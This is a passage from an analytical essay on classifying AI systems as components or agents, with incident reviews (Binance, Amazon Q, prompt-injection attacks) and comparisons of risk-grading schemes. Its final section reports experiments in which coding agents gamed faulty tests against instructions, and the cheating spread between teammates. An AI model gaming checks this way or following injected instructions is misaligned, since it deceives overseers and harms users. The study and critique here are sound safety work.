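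Agent rules would have been more useful for limiting the damage, though not all of them would have worked. The planted code started the assistant with its approval prompts turned off, and a prompt inside the harness cannot protect against someone who controls how the harness starts. Limits outside the harness would still have worked. For example, if a programmer's cloud account cannot delete the company's live systems, an assistant using that account cannot delete them either.

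The attacker didn't strictly need an agent, because code inside an editor extension usually runs with the user's own permissions. A few lines of conventional malware could have deleted the same files. Instructions in English may have been easier to write and harder for a malware scanner to recognise. That is a real advantage, but a smaller one than the phrase "tool misuse" suggests.

### The Binance theft

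In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes the attack from Binance's own report:

1. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets.
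2. In September, the attackers approached another engineer with a fake job offer. The engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers out of the wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the currency XRP, and they then moved on to bitcoin and others.

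Some coverage gave AI a larger role. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames the hack on the practice of having an AI model write software from loose descriptions. The first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool but got a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing other software. The engineer could have picked up the same copy while looking for anything else.

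Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks that AI explains very little of the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says the theft also involved a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," he said. The new element, in his view, is that the AI tool belonged to the victim. He calls it the first large incident in which the public record even raises the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI.

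Cybore sells a system that looks for suspicious activity during Zoom calls, so it benefits when companies worry about fake interviews. But Segal's list closely matches Binance's account, and his main recommendation doesn't require a Cybore product. He advises engineers to run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer they can delete afterwards.

Later statements from Binance complicate Segal's view. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that Yi He, the co-chief executive, acknowledged on 28 November that the company had loosened some staff permissions while adopting AI. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that Yi He linked the theft more directly to broad access granted for internal AI tools, although the final technical cause had not been settled.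 If Yi He is right, AI helped to weaken the defences even though it did little of the attackers' work. To make AI tools useful, a company has to give them, or the people using them, access to more systems, and an intruder can use that access without going through a model.

Neither Constantin nor Segal specifies what the internal tool could do or how Binance had classified it. If it only answered questions, it was a component that may have disclosed sensitive information to the attackers about how colleagues' systems worked. If it could run commands or deploy software, it may have carried out part of the break-in. In that case, restricting the agent to its own identity and narrow privileges might have kept it from reaching the two developers' systems.

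The thieves used valid credentials and a conventional script for the last step, so no agent rule would have covered it. The relevant protection was a limit on how much anyone could withdraw in a few minutes. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*, reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and revoked credentials connected with the affected engineers.

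Binance did take precautions with a product it regarded as an agent. According to MEXC, another exchange, Binance keeps the money managed by its customer-facing trading assistant separate from users' main accounts. So the company knew how to limit the damage an agent could do, at least where customers' money was visibly at stake. A company can easily neglect such precautions for internal tools because customers never see those tools.

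| Incident | What the AI system could do | How its owner described it | What failed | What agent rules would have added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Write and run code, and change a live database | Agent | No code enforced the ban on changes, and the agent could reach live data | Approval before deletion, which the 2025 LLM list also recommended |
| Amazon Q | Suggest code, edit files and run commands | Assistant, with newer agent features | An outsider's code got into an official release | Narrow credentials to limit the damage; approval prompts would not have helped |
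| Binance | Unclear | Unclear | Malware, stolen credentials and broad permissions | Possibly a barrier on 20 October, but none against the final withdrawals |

None of these failures is known to have come from a wrong label, but famous incidents are a poor sample, so wrong labels may still do harm. A company that mistook an agent for a component and never gave it proper logs might not notice the resulting failure, let alone report it publicly.

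### Changing sides without a new release

Amazon Q became an agent through updates from its developer. Customers can make the same change themselves, often with a single setting.

Suppose the company with the invoice assistant also buys a chat assistant for drafting letters. The chat assistant has no access to other systems, so the security team records it as a component. A month later, an employee uses the settings to connect it to a mailbox, a calendar and a shared folder. The model, the contract and the product's name have not changed, but the assistant can now read emails from strangers and perhaps send replies. The attack on GitHub's MCP tools and the ShadowLeak attack both depended on this kind of connection.

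A register of purchases cannot track such changes. If the product offers ten connectors and each employee can turn each one on or off, its single entry in the register covers 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible systems. Most of them are harmless, but the GitHub demonstration showed that the danger can come from a combination of connections, so approving connectors one at a time may not reveal the dangerous combinations.

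An office copilot may at first only answer questions from the company's documents. When a department asks for more, an administrator can enable actions for the whole workforce at once, such as sending messages or updating customer records. In the EchoLeak attack, data could leave Copilot only through the chat window. If an administrator had enabled an action that sent messages without confirmation, the same hostile email could also have caused data to leave in those messages, and a safer chat window would not have prevented that.

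The administrator may not think of this as a security decision, because the vendor has already passed the company's review and the new action appears in a menu alongside settings for fonts and languages. The employees who use the copilot might not hear about the change.

The programmer is usually the one who switches a coding assistant from component to agent. In one mode, the assistant suggests a few lines of code, and the programmer reads them and decides whether to use them. In another, it edits files and runs commands, with an approval prompt before each step. If the programmer then turns off the prompts, the assistant has gone from a component to a highly autonomous agent on the same computer, possibly within an afternoon.

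Vendors can also change how much an agent does alone by changing its default settings. Anthropic did this when it made automatic checks the standard setting in Claude Code, replacing most approval prompts, even for customers who had never opened the settings. The automatic check may well be safer than a tired programmer, but a customer's earlier assessment of the approval process would now be out of date.

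Some advice on adopting agents encourages companies to cross the line. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on AI in small and medium-sized firms, describes three patterns. In the first, the agent only reads, and can search, compare and draft. In the second, it prepares records or emails for a person to confirm. In the third, it handles narrowly defined standard cases by itself and refers every exception to a person. Koch and Wellbrock present these as stages through which a company gradually builds trust. The invoice assistant would move from version C towards a restricted form of version E.

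This is a sensible way to introduce an agent, but it means a successful deployment will end up doing more than its first assessment covered. Koch and Wellbrock therefore want an agent register and a process for reviewing changes to prompts, models, tools and sources of information. They have not tested the framework in a company. A small firm may find it hard to review every prompt change when there could be several a day.

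A company could avoid repeated reviews by classifying each product according to the most it could ever do. That would be safe, but almost every major chat assistant would count as an agent, including one that an employee uses only to correct spelling. Alternatively, the company could lock the settings so that employees cannot add connectors and administrators need a security review to enable actions. A classification made at purchase can then stay accurate for a long time. Locking works for software that the company manages, but it doesn't cover personal accounts that employees use for work or stop a vendor from changing the product.

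### How people use agents in practice

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic public survey of agent products, documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and developers' replies. Twelve were chat products with tools, five operated a web browser, and thirteen were platforms that businesses use to build agents for their own work.

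The business platforms are the hardest to place. Staufer and colleagues rated autonomy on a five-level scale, with higher levels leaving the user less to do. The platforms were at levels 1 to 2 while a customer was designing an agent, because the customer specified each part. They were at levels 3 to 5 once the finished agent was running, and an event such as an incoming email, rather than a person's request, often started the agent. A buyer who judged such a platform from a demonstration of its design screen would underestimate its autonomy.

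The index also shows how little buyers can learn from developers about safety testing. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Developers may have run tests without publishing the results. The researchers have no product to sell, which makes the index more trustworthy than most figures on agents. But they selected products that already had a good deal of agency, so the index can't be used to estimate what share of all AI products are agents.

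Looking at products alone is not enough, because two customers can use the same one very differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new Claude Code users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newcomers, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but the two groups may also differ in other ways, because people who disliked or distrusted the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

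Autonomy also grew between product releases. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted turns lasted less than 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. The increase was fairly smooth, with no jump each time Anthropic released a new model. So at least part of it came from how people used the agent, including the size of the tasks they gave it. The typical turn still lasted only about 45 seconds. A rule that required a new assessment only when the model changed would have missed much of this growth.

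Anthropic also examined about a million tool calls from its business customers' software. Nearly half were for software engineering. About 80% appeared to come from systems with some safeguard, such as limited permissions or an approval step, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

If irreversible actions, at 0.8% of calls, were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of taking at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They are almost certainly not spread evenly. An agent that edits code may never take such an action, while one that emails customers takes one with every email it sends. A small group of deployments therefore probably accounts for most of the irreversible actions, which supports some kind of dividing line. Having tools seems a poor criterion for identifying that group, since every system in the sample had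 them.

Anthropic sells these products and has an interest in showing that customers use them responsibly. It also used Claude to classify the calls individually, and a single call does not always show whether a person approved it. The figures cover one company's customers in early 2026, before longer-running models and automatic checks became common. They are therefore better evidence that use changes over time than of how much autonomy agents have now.

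### Can organisations tell agents from people?

A company has to know where its agents are before it can treat them separately. Koch and Wellbrock cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an AI agent's activity from a person's. They do not give the sample size or say who paid for the survey. Security vendors often sponsor such surveys, and those that sell identity software benefit if companies believe their current systems are inadequate. The exact percentage therefore deserves less weight than the problem it describes.

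If an agent signs in with an employee's account, the log records everything the agent does under the employee's name, so an investigator cannot easily tell whether the employee or the agent deleted a file. If the agent shares a service account with other programs, the log records the name of the shared account, and there may be several programs to suspect.

Koch and Wellbrock, like the five-country agencies, want each agent to have its own identity, which would also make agents much easier to count. But a company has to recognise an agent before it can give it an identity, and an employee who connects a chat assistant to a mailbox normally uses their own account. Agents set up this way are the most likely to be missing from the register.

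Companies can partly avoid this problem by watching for connections instead of agents. Many business systems record when a user allows another program to access an account. An administrator who reviewed those records would find the chat assistant and its three new connections without first deciding whether it was an agent. This method would miss software that runs entirely on an employee's computer, as many coding agents do.

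### Clear cases at both ends

The systems that move or resist classification do not make the distinction useless. Two cases involving cryptocurrency show how different the ends can be.

Coinkite, a Canadian company, makes Coldcard, a device for storing bitcoin. According to OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, Coinkite used AI tools to review the device's built-in software. The tools missed a serious flaw in how several parts of the software interacted, and attackers stole more than $100 million in bitcoin. In this role the AI was a component, because it read code and reported problems but had no part in moving the money.

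OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026) describes the opposite case. Trust Wallet released a kit that lets AI agents carry out real transactions on more than 25 blockchains (shared records of who owns a cryptocurrency), within rules the user sets. An agent built with it can spend money without asking anyone first. OECD lists the product as a possible future hazard and reports no loss from it.

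These cases suggest that components should not be treated as the safe category. The clear component, the reviewer, is connected with a loss of $100 million, while the clear agent has so far been connected with none. This comparison slightly overstates the reviewer's part in the loss, because the reviewer did not create the flaw it missed, and human reviewers can miss such flaws too. Even so, precautions applied only to agents would not have protected Coinkite's customers.

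The cases also show why the two kinds of system need different precautions. An agent that spends money should have its own credentials, so that its owner can set a limit, trace each payment and cut off access without locking out anyone else. It should also have its own wallet holding no more than the user can afford to lose, as Binance arranged for its trading assistant. A separate wallet would not have helped Coinkite, because its AI code reviewer had nothing to spend. Coinkite needed a second kind of test that checked how the parts of its software worked together, and someone who did not assume the code was sound because the AI had reported no problems.

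## Would grading systems work better than one line?

Coinkite's code reviewer and an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet are easy to classify. A chat assistant that is connected to a mailbox a month after purchase is harder, because under a yes-or-no label the connection either moves it into the other category or makes no difference. Grading schemes replace the label with a level, a score or a list of properties, so that precautions can increase with a system's capabilities. But the schemes measure quite different things, and few come with evidence that two people would give the same system the same grade.

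### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, grades agents by how much they leave to the user. It names each level after the user's role. For version E of the invoice assistant, which can look up suppliers, keep notes and make payments, the levels might work like this:

| Level | User's role | How version E might work |
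|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk plans the work and asks for help with single steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the assistant share the invoices, and the clerk can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The assistant plans and does the work, but asks the clerk for advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant works alone until it gets stuck or needs approval for an important payment |
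| 5 | Observer | The assistant pays every invoice, and the clerk can only read the log or switch it off |

The essay treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how skilled an agent is and which tools it has. An agent that can only use a calculator might run all day without supervision, which puts it at level 5 even though it can do almost no harm. Version E could do far more damage at level 4. The levels describe how an agent is supervised, so a company would still need some other measure of risk.

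The essay proposes assigning levels by testing an agent with a user on standby. In the first round the user gives no help, and an agent that reaches a set success rate is at level 5. If it falls short, the tester repeats the tasks with the user giving approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. This measures the least help an agent needs to reach that rate, which may differ from the supervision it gets in practice. An error-prone payment agent that never asks permission could fail the first round and get a lower level than a competent one, even though both would pay invoices unsupervised.

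The essay also proposes certificates from an independent body stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and working environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. The chat assistant would therefore need a renewal when it gained access to a mailbox. But a product with ten optional connectors would need many renewals, even if the body handled minor changes quickly.

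Level 4 depends on an approver who pays attention. The essay lists "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem, and Anthropic's test of approval prompts suggests it is serious. The company's automatic check caught 89% of dangerous commands, far more than the human reviewers. Anthropic sells the product that contains this check, so someone outside the company needs to repeat the comparison. If the result holds, replacing the human approver with the automatic check would make an agent safer while moving it up the autonomy scale.

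### Two frameworks called ARC

GovTech's Agentic Risk & Capability Framework and the TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework share the abbreviation ARC, but GovTech's produces a list of risks to deal with, while TrustX's assigns one of three tiers.

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, set out the GovTech method. An organisation goes through four steps:

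1. It lists the system's elements. These are its components (the model, instructions, tools and memory), its design (how agents connect, what each may access and how the organisation monitors them) and its capabilities, such as running code or making payments.
2. It looks up the risks that come with those elements in a register. Each risk combines an element with a way of failing and the harm that would result.
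3. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood.
4. It chooses a minimum score for each, keeps the risks that reach both, and applies the controls that the register recommends for them.

Khoo and colleagues list capabilities instead of individual tools because one tool can allow many actions, and different tools can allow the same action. For example, GitHub's MCP tools can both read proposed changes and add code.

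Khoo and colleagues work through two imaginary systems. A research assistant that searches the web starts with 38 risks, of which 10 remain after scoring, and these require 17 controls. A coding agent that builds and deploys web applications starts with 48 risks and keeps 25. The second system is riskier, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the imaginary company with the research assistant ignored risks with a likelihood below 4, while the one with the coding agent ignored only those below 3. Khoo and colleagues leave testing the risks and controls to future work.

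The TrustX framework comes from the Responsible AI Institute. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, ask an assessor to score a system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

- how closely people supervise it, how widely its decisions apply, and whether its actions build on one another
- what it may do, how many systems it reaches, and how many people a failure would affect
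- how long it remembers, whether anyone can undo its actions, and whether it controls other agents
- how sensitive its data is, whether it combines data in harmful ways, and how data can leave

A system goes in Tier 3, the highest, if it scores 3 on any dimension or reaches level 5 on the autonomy scale above. It qualifies for Tier 1 only if it scores 1 on every dimension. Tier 2 calls for measures such as an off switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 adds outside validation and reports to regulators, and may require the board's approval before deployment.

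Liu and colleagues also average the twelve scores and place a system in at least Tier 2 if the average is 1.5 or more. But the average can never change the tier, because it can only reach 1.5 if at least one score is 2 or higher, and any such score already puts the system in at least Tier 2. So the highest single score determines the tier, unless the autonomy level raises it.

This is partly deliberate, because Liu and colleagues don't want several low scores to hide one serious danger. Their example is a system that advises doctors or bankers and takes no actions. Its average score is only 1.42, but it scores a 3 for reading regulated data, which puts it in Tier 3.

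Their other examples are less convincing. An agent that makes purchases and payments is in Tier 2, below the adviser, because it scores 1 for what it may do, even though the rubric gives full authority to execute transactions a 3. A coding tool that only suggests the next few lines is also in Tier 2, although Liu and colleagues say elsewhere that they expect such tools in Tier 1. None of their seven examples is in Tier 1. If the designers of a rubric apply it inconsistently, other assessors probably will too.

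The seven profiles are illustrations, not assessments of real products. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, but they don't report whether different assessors reach the same tier or whether Tier 3 systems cause more harm than Tier 2 systems.

### Rules without scores

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses three yes-or-no criteria instead of a score. They are whether an agent can do each of the following within one session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. An agent may meet any two of these criteria. If it needs to meet all three, it should operate only under supervision, which means human approval or another reliable check.

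Meta's example, like OWASP's for excessive agency, is an email assistant that a hostile message tricks into forwarding private mail. The developer can prevent this attack by removing any one property. The assistant could read only trusted senders, work without access to the real inbox, or ask a person to check each message before it is sent.

Version E has all three properties. The company could accept invoices only from senders it has verified, or have a clerk approve each payment. Removing E's access to sensitive systems isn't realistic, because it needs that access to make payments.

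Many deployed agents already have two of the properties. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 69.0% of the systems in its survey retrieved confidential or sensitive data and 65.5% took live input from users, so at least 34.5% did both (69.0 + 65.5 − 100). User input is not always untrusted, since about half the systems served a company's own employees. When it is untrusted, the rule allows these agents to read but not to act without supervision. Six teams in the study had already restricted their agents to reading.

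The rule extends Willison's older warning about the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the extension because the trifecta covers only data theft, while an injected instruction can also make an agent delete files or move money.

On reflection, Willison objected to one of the pairs. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe, but an agent with those two properties can do harm even if it never sees private data. He noted that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta later revised the diagram. Its article had already warned that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. For example, an agent could satisfy the rule and still misread a genuine invoice and pay ten times the right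 amount.

Mend.io proposes three questions for every AI component in a company's inventory:

1. Can it call tools or invoke other systems?
2. Does it keep information between sessions?
3. What can it write to, and what lies downstream of that?

Mend.io sells products that find and list AI components, so it benefits if companies decide they need such an inventory. The questions are still useful without its products. The first two closely follow OWASP's features, but the third asks for a description instead of a yes or no. For version F, the answer would be that the model writes one word, and a program that pays invoices reads it. A security team learns more from that description than from any score. The weakness is that no answer triggers a set requirement, so the company still has to decide what to do about each one.

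### Classifying the six invoice assistants

The table applies these approaches to the six versions of the invoice assistant. The control-flow column shows whether the model chooses its own next steps. The TrustX tiers are based on the assumption that invoices and supplier records are confidential but not regulated.

| Version | OWASP, all three features required | OWASP, any one feature enough | Control flow | TrustX tier | Rule of Two |
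|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: summary only | Component | Component | Not an agent | 2 | One property; allowed |
| B: fixed lookup | Component | Component | Not an agent | 2 | Two; allowed |
| C: chooses its own lookups | Component | Agent | Agent | 2 | Two; allowed |
| D: C with lasting notes | Component | Agent | Agent | 3 | Two, or three if saving a note counts as a change |
| E: D with payments | Agent | Agent | Agent | 3 | Three; needs supervision |
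| F: writes "approve", and a program pays | Component | Agent | Not an agent | 3, or 2 for the model alone | Three, or one for the model alone |

Under all the approaches, E needs the most care, while A and B either are not agents or can run without special supervision. TrustX still puts A in its middle tier because invoices are confidential.

The approaches classify C differently because they measure different things. C chooses its own steps and has tools, so it is an agent by control flow and on OWASP's looser reading. But it cannot change a record or send anything out, so TrustX and the Rule of Two group it with B. That is reasonable as a judgement about damage, but it hides how much harder C is to test than B. None of TrustX's twelve dimensions measures who chooses the next step. GovTech's framework partly does, because it counts "tool use" as a capability only when an agent can choose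 between tools.

The Rule of Two is more informative about C than a tier is, because it shows what would make C dangerous. C has two of the three properties, so one new tool could put it over the limit. A tool that fetches web pages would be enough, because it can also send data out.

Letting one score decide the tier can be too strict for D. D scores 3 for memory because its notes persist, which puts it in the same tier as E. A company might then need outside validation and board approval for a read-only assistant, when it could reduce most of the added risk by checking what goes into the notes. The Rule of Two may be too lenient for D because it counts properties within one session. A note saved from a fraudulent invoice in March can enter an April session that otherwise contains only trusted documents.

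F is the hardest case. Both OWASP's stricter reading and the control-flow definition miss it, because its model has no tools and chooses no steps. The other schemes can catch it, but only if the assessor counts the payment program as part of the system. An assessor who examines the model alone would see something that reads an invoice and writes a word, and would give F the same result as A. The definition of business transactions in GovTech's current guide has the same problem. It covers systems that initiate, authorise and carry out payments by themselves, which describes F's model and payment program together but neither alone.

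Assessors who grade systems still have to draw a line. For F, they must decide where the system under assessment ends, instead of whether it is a component or an agent. Mend.io's third question handles this best, because an assessor who asks what lies downstream will find the payment program without first deciding whether it is part of the system.

### Do scores hide value judgements?

A tier depends on someone's judgment of how bad each property is, even though it looks like a measurement. TrustX gives long-term memory the same weight as irreversible actions, since a 3 for either leads to the same tier. In GovTech's framework, a company that tolerates more risk can shorten its list by raising the minimum scores.

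In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) measured how much such decisions matter. Their scheme rates how well developers have engineered an agent, on eight levels, and they applied it to 30 public code repositories. When they varied the scoring weights and similar settings at random 2,000 times, no trial changed the final level of more than one repository. When they relaxed the minimum for safety features by one point, 13 of the 30 repositories changed level. The results therefore depended much more on this minimum, which they had set by their own judgement, than on the weights.

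Designers also choose what to leave out. TrustX has no dimension for whether strangers can write the text a model reads, although the Rule of Two starts with that question. TrustX also has no dimension for how often the model is wrong, so a company could replace version F's model with one that makes twice as many mistakes and keep the same tier.

Expert opinion may not be a reliable guide to these choices. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of candidate risks for OWASP's list with the incident record. Agreement was 0.20, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the uncertainty range included zero. Experts ranked the poisoning of persistent memory 4th, but it came 16th in the incident record. They ranked misinformation 13th, but it came 2nd. TrustX emphasizes memory and doesn't mention wrong answers, which matches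 the experts' ranking. The incident record can't simply replace expert judgement, though, because it has gaps too, since a victim may never notice a poisoned memory.

The best reply to this objection is that a single line also contains value judgements. OWASP's three features leave out reversibility and the number of people affected, and a reader who sees only the final label cannot tell. A published rubric at least makes such choices easy to challenge. Anyone can compare TrustX's payment agent with TrustX's scoring rules and notice the mismatch.

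### Would two assessors give the same grade?

A company that gets Tier 2 from one assessor and Tier 3 from another has a good reason to hire the first. The GovTech and TrustX papers contain no figures on agreement between assessors. Several studies have measured it for similar tasks, but their results vary widely.

Agreement was lowest among experts who gave broad judgements. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts graded 75 add-on skills for medical research agents. They gave the same grade to 28 skills (37%) and were within one grade of each other on 75%. *MedSkillAudit* attributes the low agreement partly to the lack of shared reference examples before grading began.

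Two assessors did better in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), where they scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly in 60% of 30 cases and within one level in 96.7%. They disagreed mostly when documents described a safeguard but contained no proof that the software enforced it.

In a scheme like TrustX, a difference of one level can change the tier because the highest score decides it. This rule protects against overlooking a danger, but it also means that a single mistaken score can put a system in the wrong tier. Suppose a system deserves no 3s, but an assessor has a 5% chance of mistakenly giving it one on each of the 12 dimensions. If the mistakes are independent, the system has a 46% chance of landing in Tier 3 (1 − 0.95¹²).

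*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of threats to a payment protocol for AI agents, found much higher agreement. Eight independent raters scored 25 threats using OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which combines a standard severity score for software flaws with ten factors specific to agents. Pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92.3% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.80, though with so few threats the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.98.

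These raters had several advantages. They practised on two examples first, and the questionnaire specified exactly how each system was set up. They also answered narrow questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated the band from their answers. The comparison suggests that assessors agree more when they report specific facts and a formula determines the grade.

Graders also need to see the same facts. Naik and colleagues used language models as judges, and a second panel given the same files matched the first panel's level for 27 of 30 repositories. When the selection of files changed as well, the levels matched for only 11 of 22, which is no better than chance. The levels differed because one panel could find the code for a safety feature and the other could not. A vendor that chooses which documents to supply could therefore influence its grade considerably.

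None of this proves that a single line would be more consistent. Two assessors who read OWASP's three features differently would disagree about C, D and F, half of the invoice assistants. A line avoids disagreement only when its wording makes clear which side real systems fall on.

### Thresholds and enforcement

Once grades trigger duties, they also create lines, and TrustX would then have two lines instead of one. If a law required outside validation for Tier 3, companies would argue about whether a score should be 2 or 3, much as they now argue about whether a product is an agent.

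Grades can still make these disputes matter less, depending on how the scheme assigns precautions. In TrustX, adding lasting notes to version C raises the whole system a tier and brings in the full set of stricter controls. In GovTech's framework, the same change adds the risks associated with memory and the controls for those risks. An assessor who misjudges the notes gets those controls wrong, but the mistake doesn't mean the company needs board approval for its supplier lookups. This is a strong argument for grading, but only when precautions depend on individual capabilities instead of a total.

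Grades are harder to enforce than a single line. A customer can write "the product cannot make payments" into a contract and test whether it is true. A claim that some failure has a likelihood of 3 rather than 4 is much harder to check, and the vendor making it has a reason to prefer the lower number. Grades from an independent body would help, as would a rule that high grades require strong evidence. Naik and colleagues, for example, allow at most two of their seven stripes for documents and code alone, and require evidence from actual runs for anything higher. Small companies may not be able to afford these measures for every internal tool.

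The Rule of Two comes closest to combining the two approaches. It has only three questions, which a developer can answer without training, and the answers lead to a definite result. This simplicity also means it gives the wrong result for some systems, because each exception that would make it more accurate would make it harder to remember and enforce.

Strict grading also has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues consider the objection that their scheme could discourage useful products, and mention software that takes notes during medical appointments. Britain's National Health Service adopted it despite its high-risk features, and they report that it greatly improved efficiency. They reply that flagging dangers early helps a product last. That may be true when Tier 3 leads to better safeguards, but if nearly every useful system lands in Tier 3, a safety team can no longer use the tier to decide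 where to look first.

### Risks that arise between agents

All of these schemes mainly assess one system at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows why that can be misleading. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid registered the plans in advance and ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. About four-fifths of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

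Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade agents from writing code to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could fail the test or report it, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence telling the teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

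In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70% versus 32%). This effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. Warnings worked less well once a cheat had been marked as accepted. In a separate team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had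 no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted in the record.

An assessor who tested one of these agents alone would see the 7% rate and might reasonably give it a good grade. But if 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is about 69% (1 − 0.93¹⁶), and a single accepted cheat was enough to spread the behaviour. TrustX gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member, which catches a group with one dangerous agent but misses a group whose agents behave well alone and badly together. GovTech's framework examines how agents connect, so an assessor can record the risk, but it doesn't provide a way to measure it.

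The model still matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments were narrow. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They are strong evidence that testing agents separately can miss a serious problem, but they can't show how often that problem occurs in companies.

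Agents can also break a rule together without any of them cheating. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) simulated an organisation with 17 agents in seven departments, where each agent had access only to its own department's data and rules. For example, one agent might properly pass customer records to another, which might then send them to a supplier because it had no information that they were confidential. Depending on the test, the agents broke the organisation's rules on sharing data in 14% to 98% of cases. By comparison, a simple rule-based program with access to every department's data labels and sharing permissions could recognise violations that no single agent had enough information to detect.
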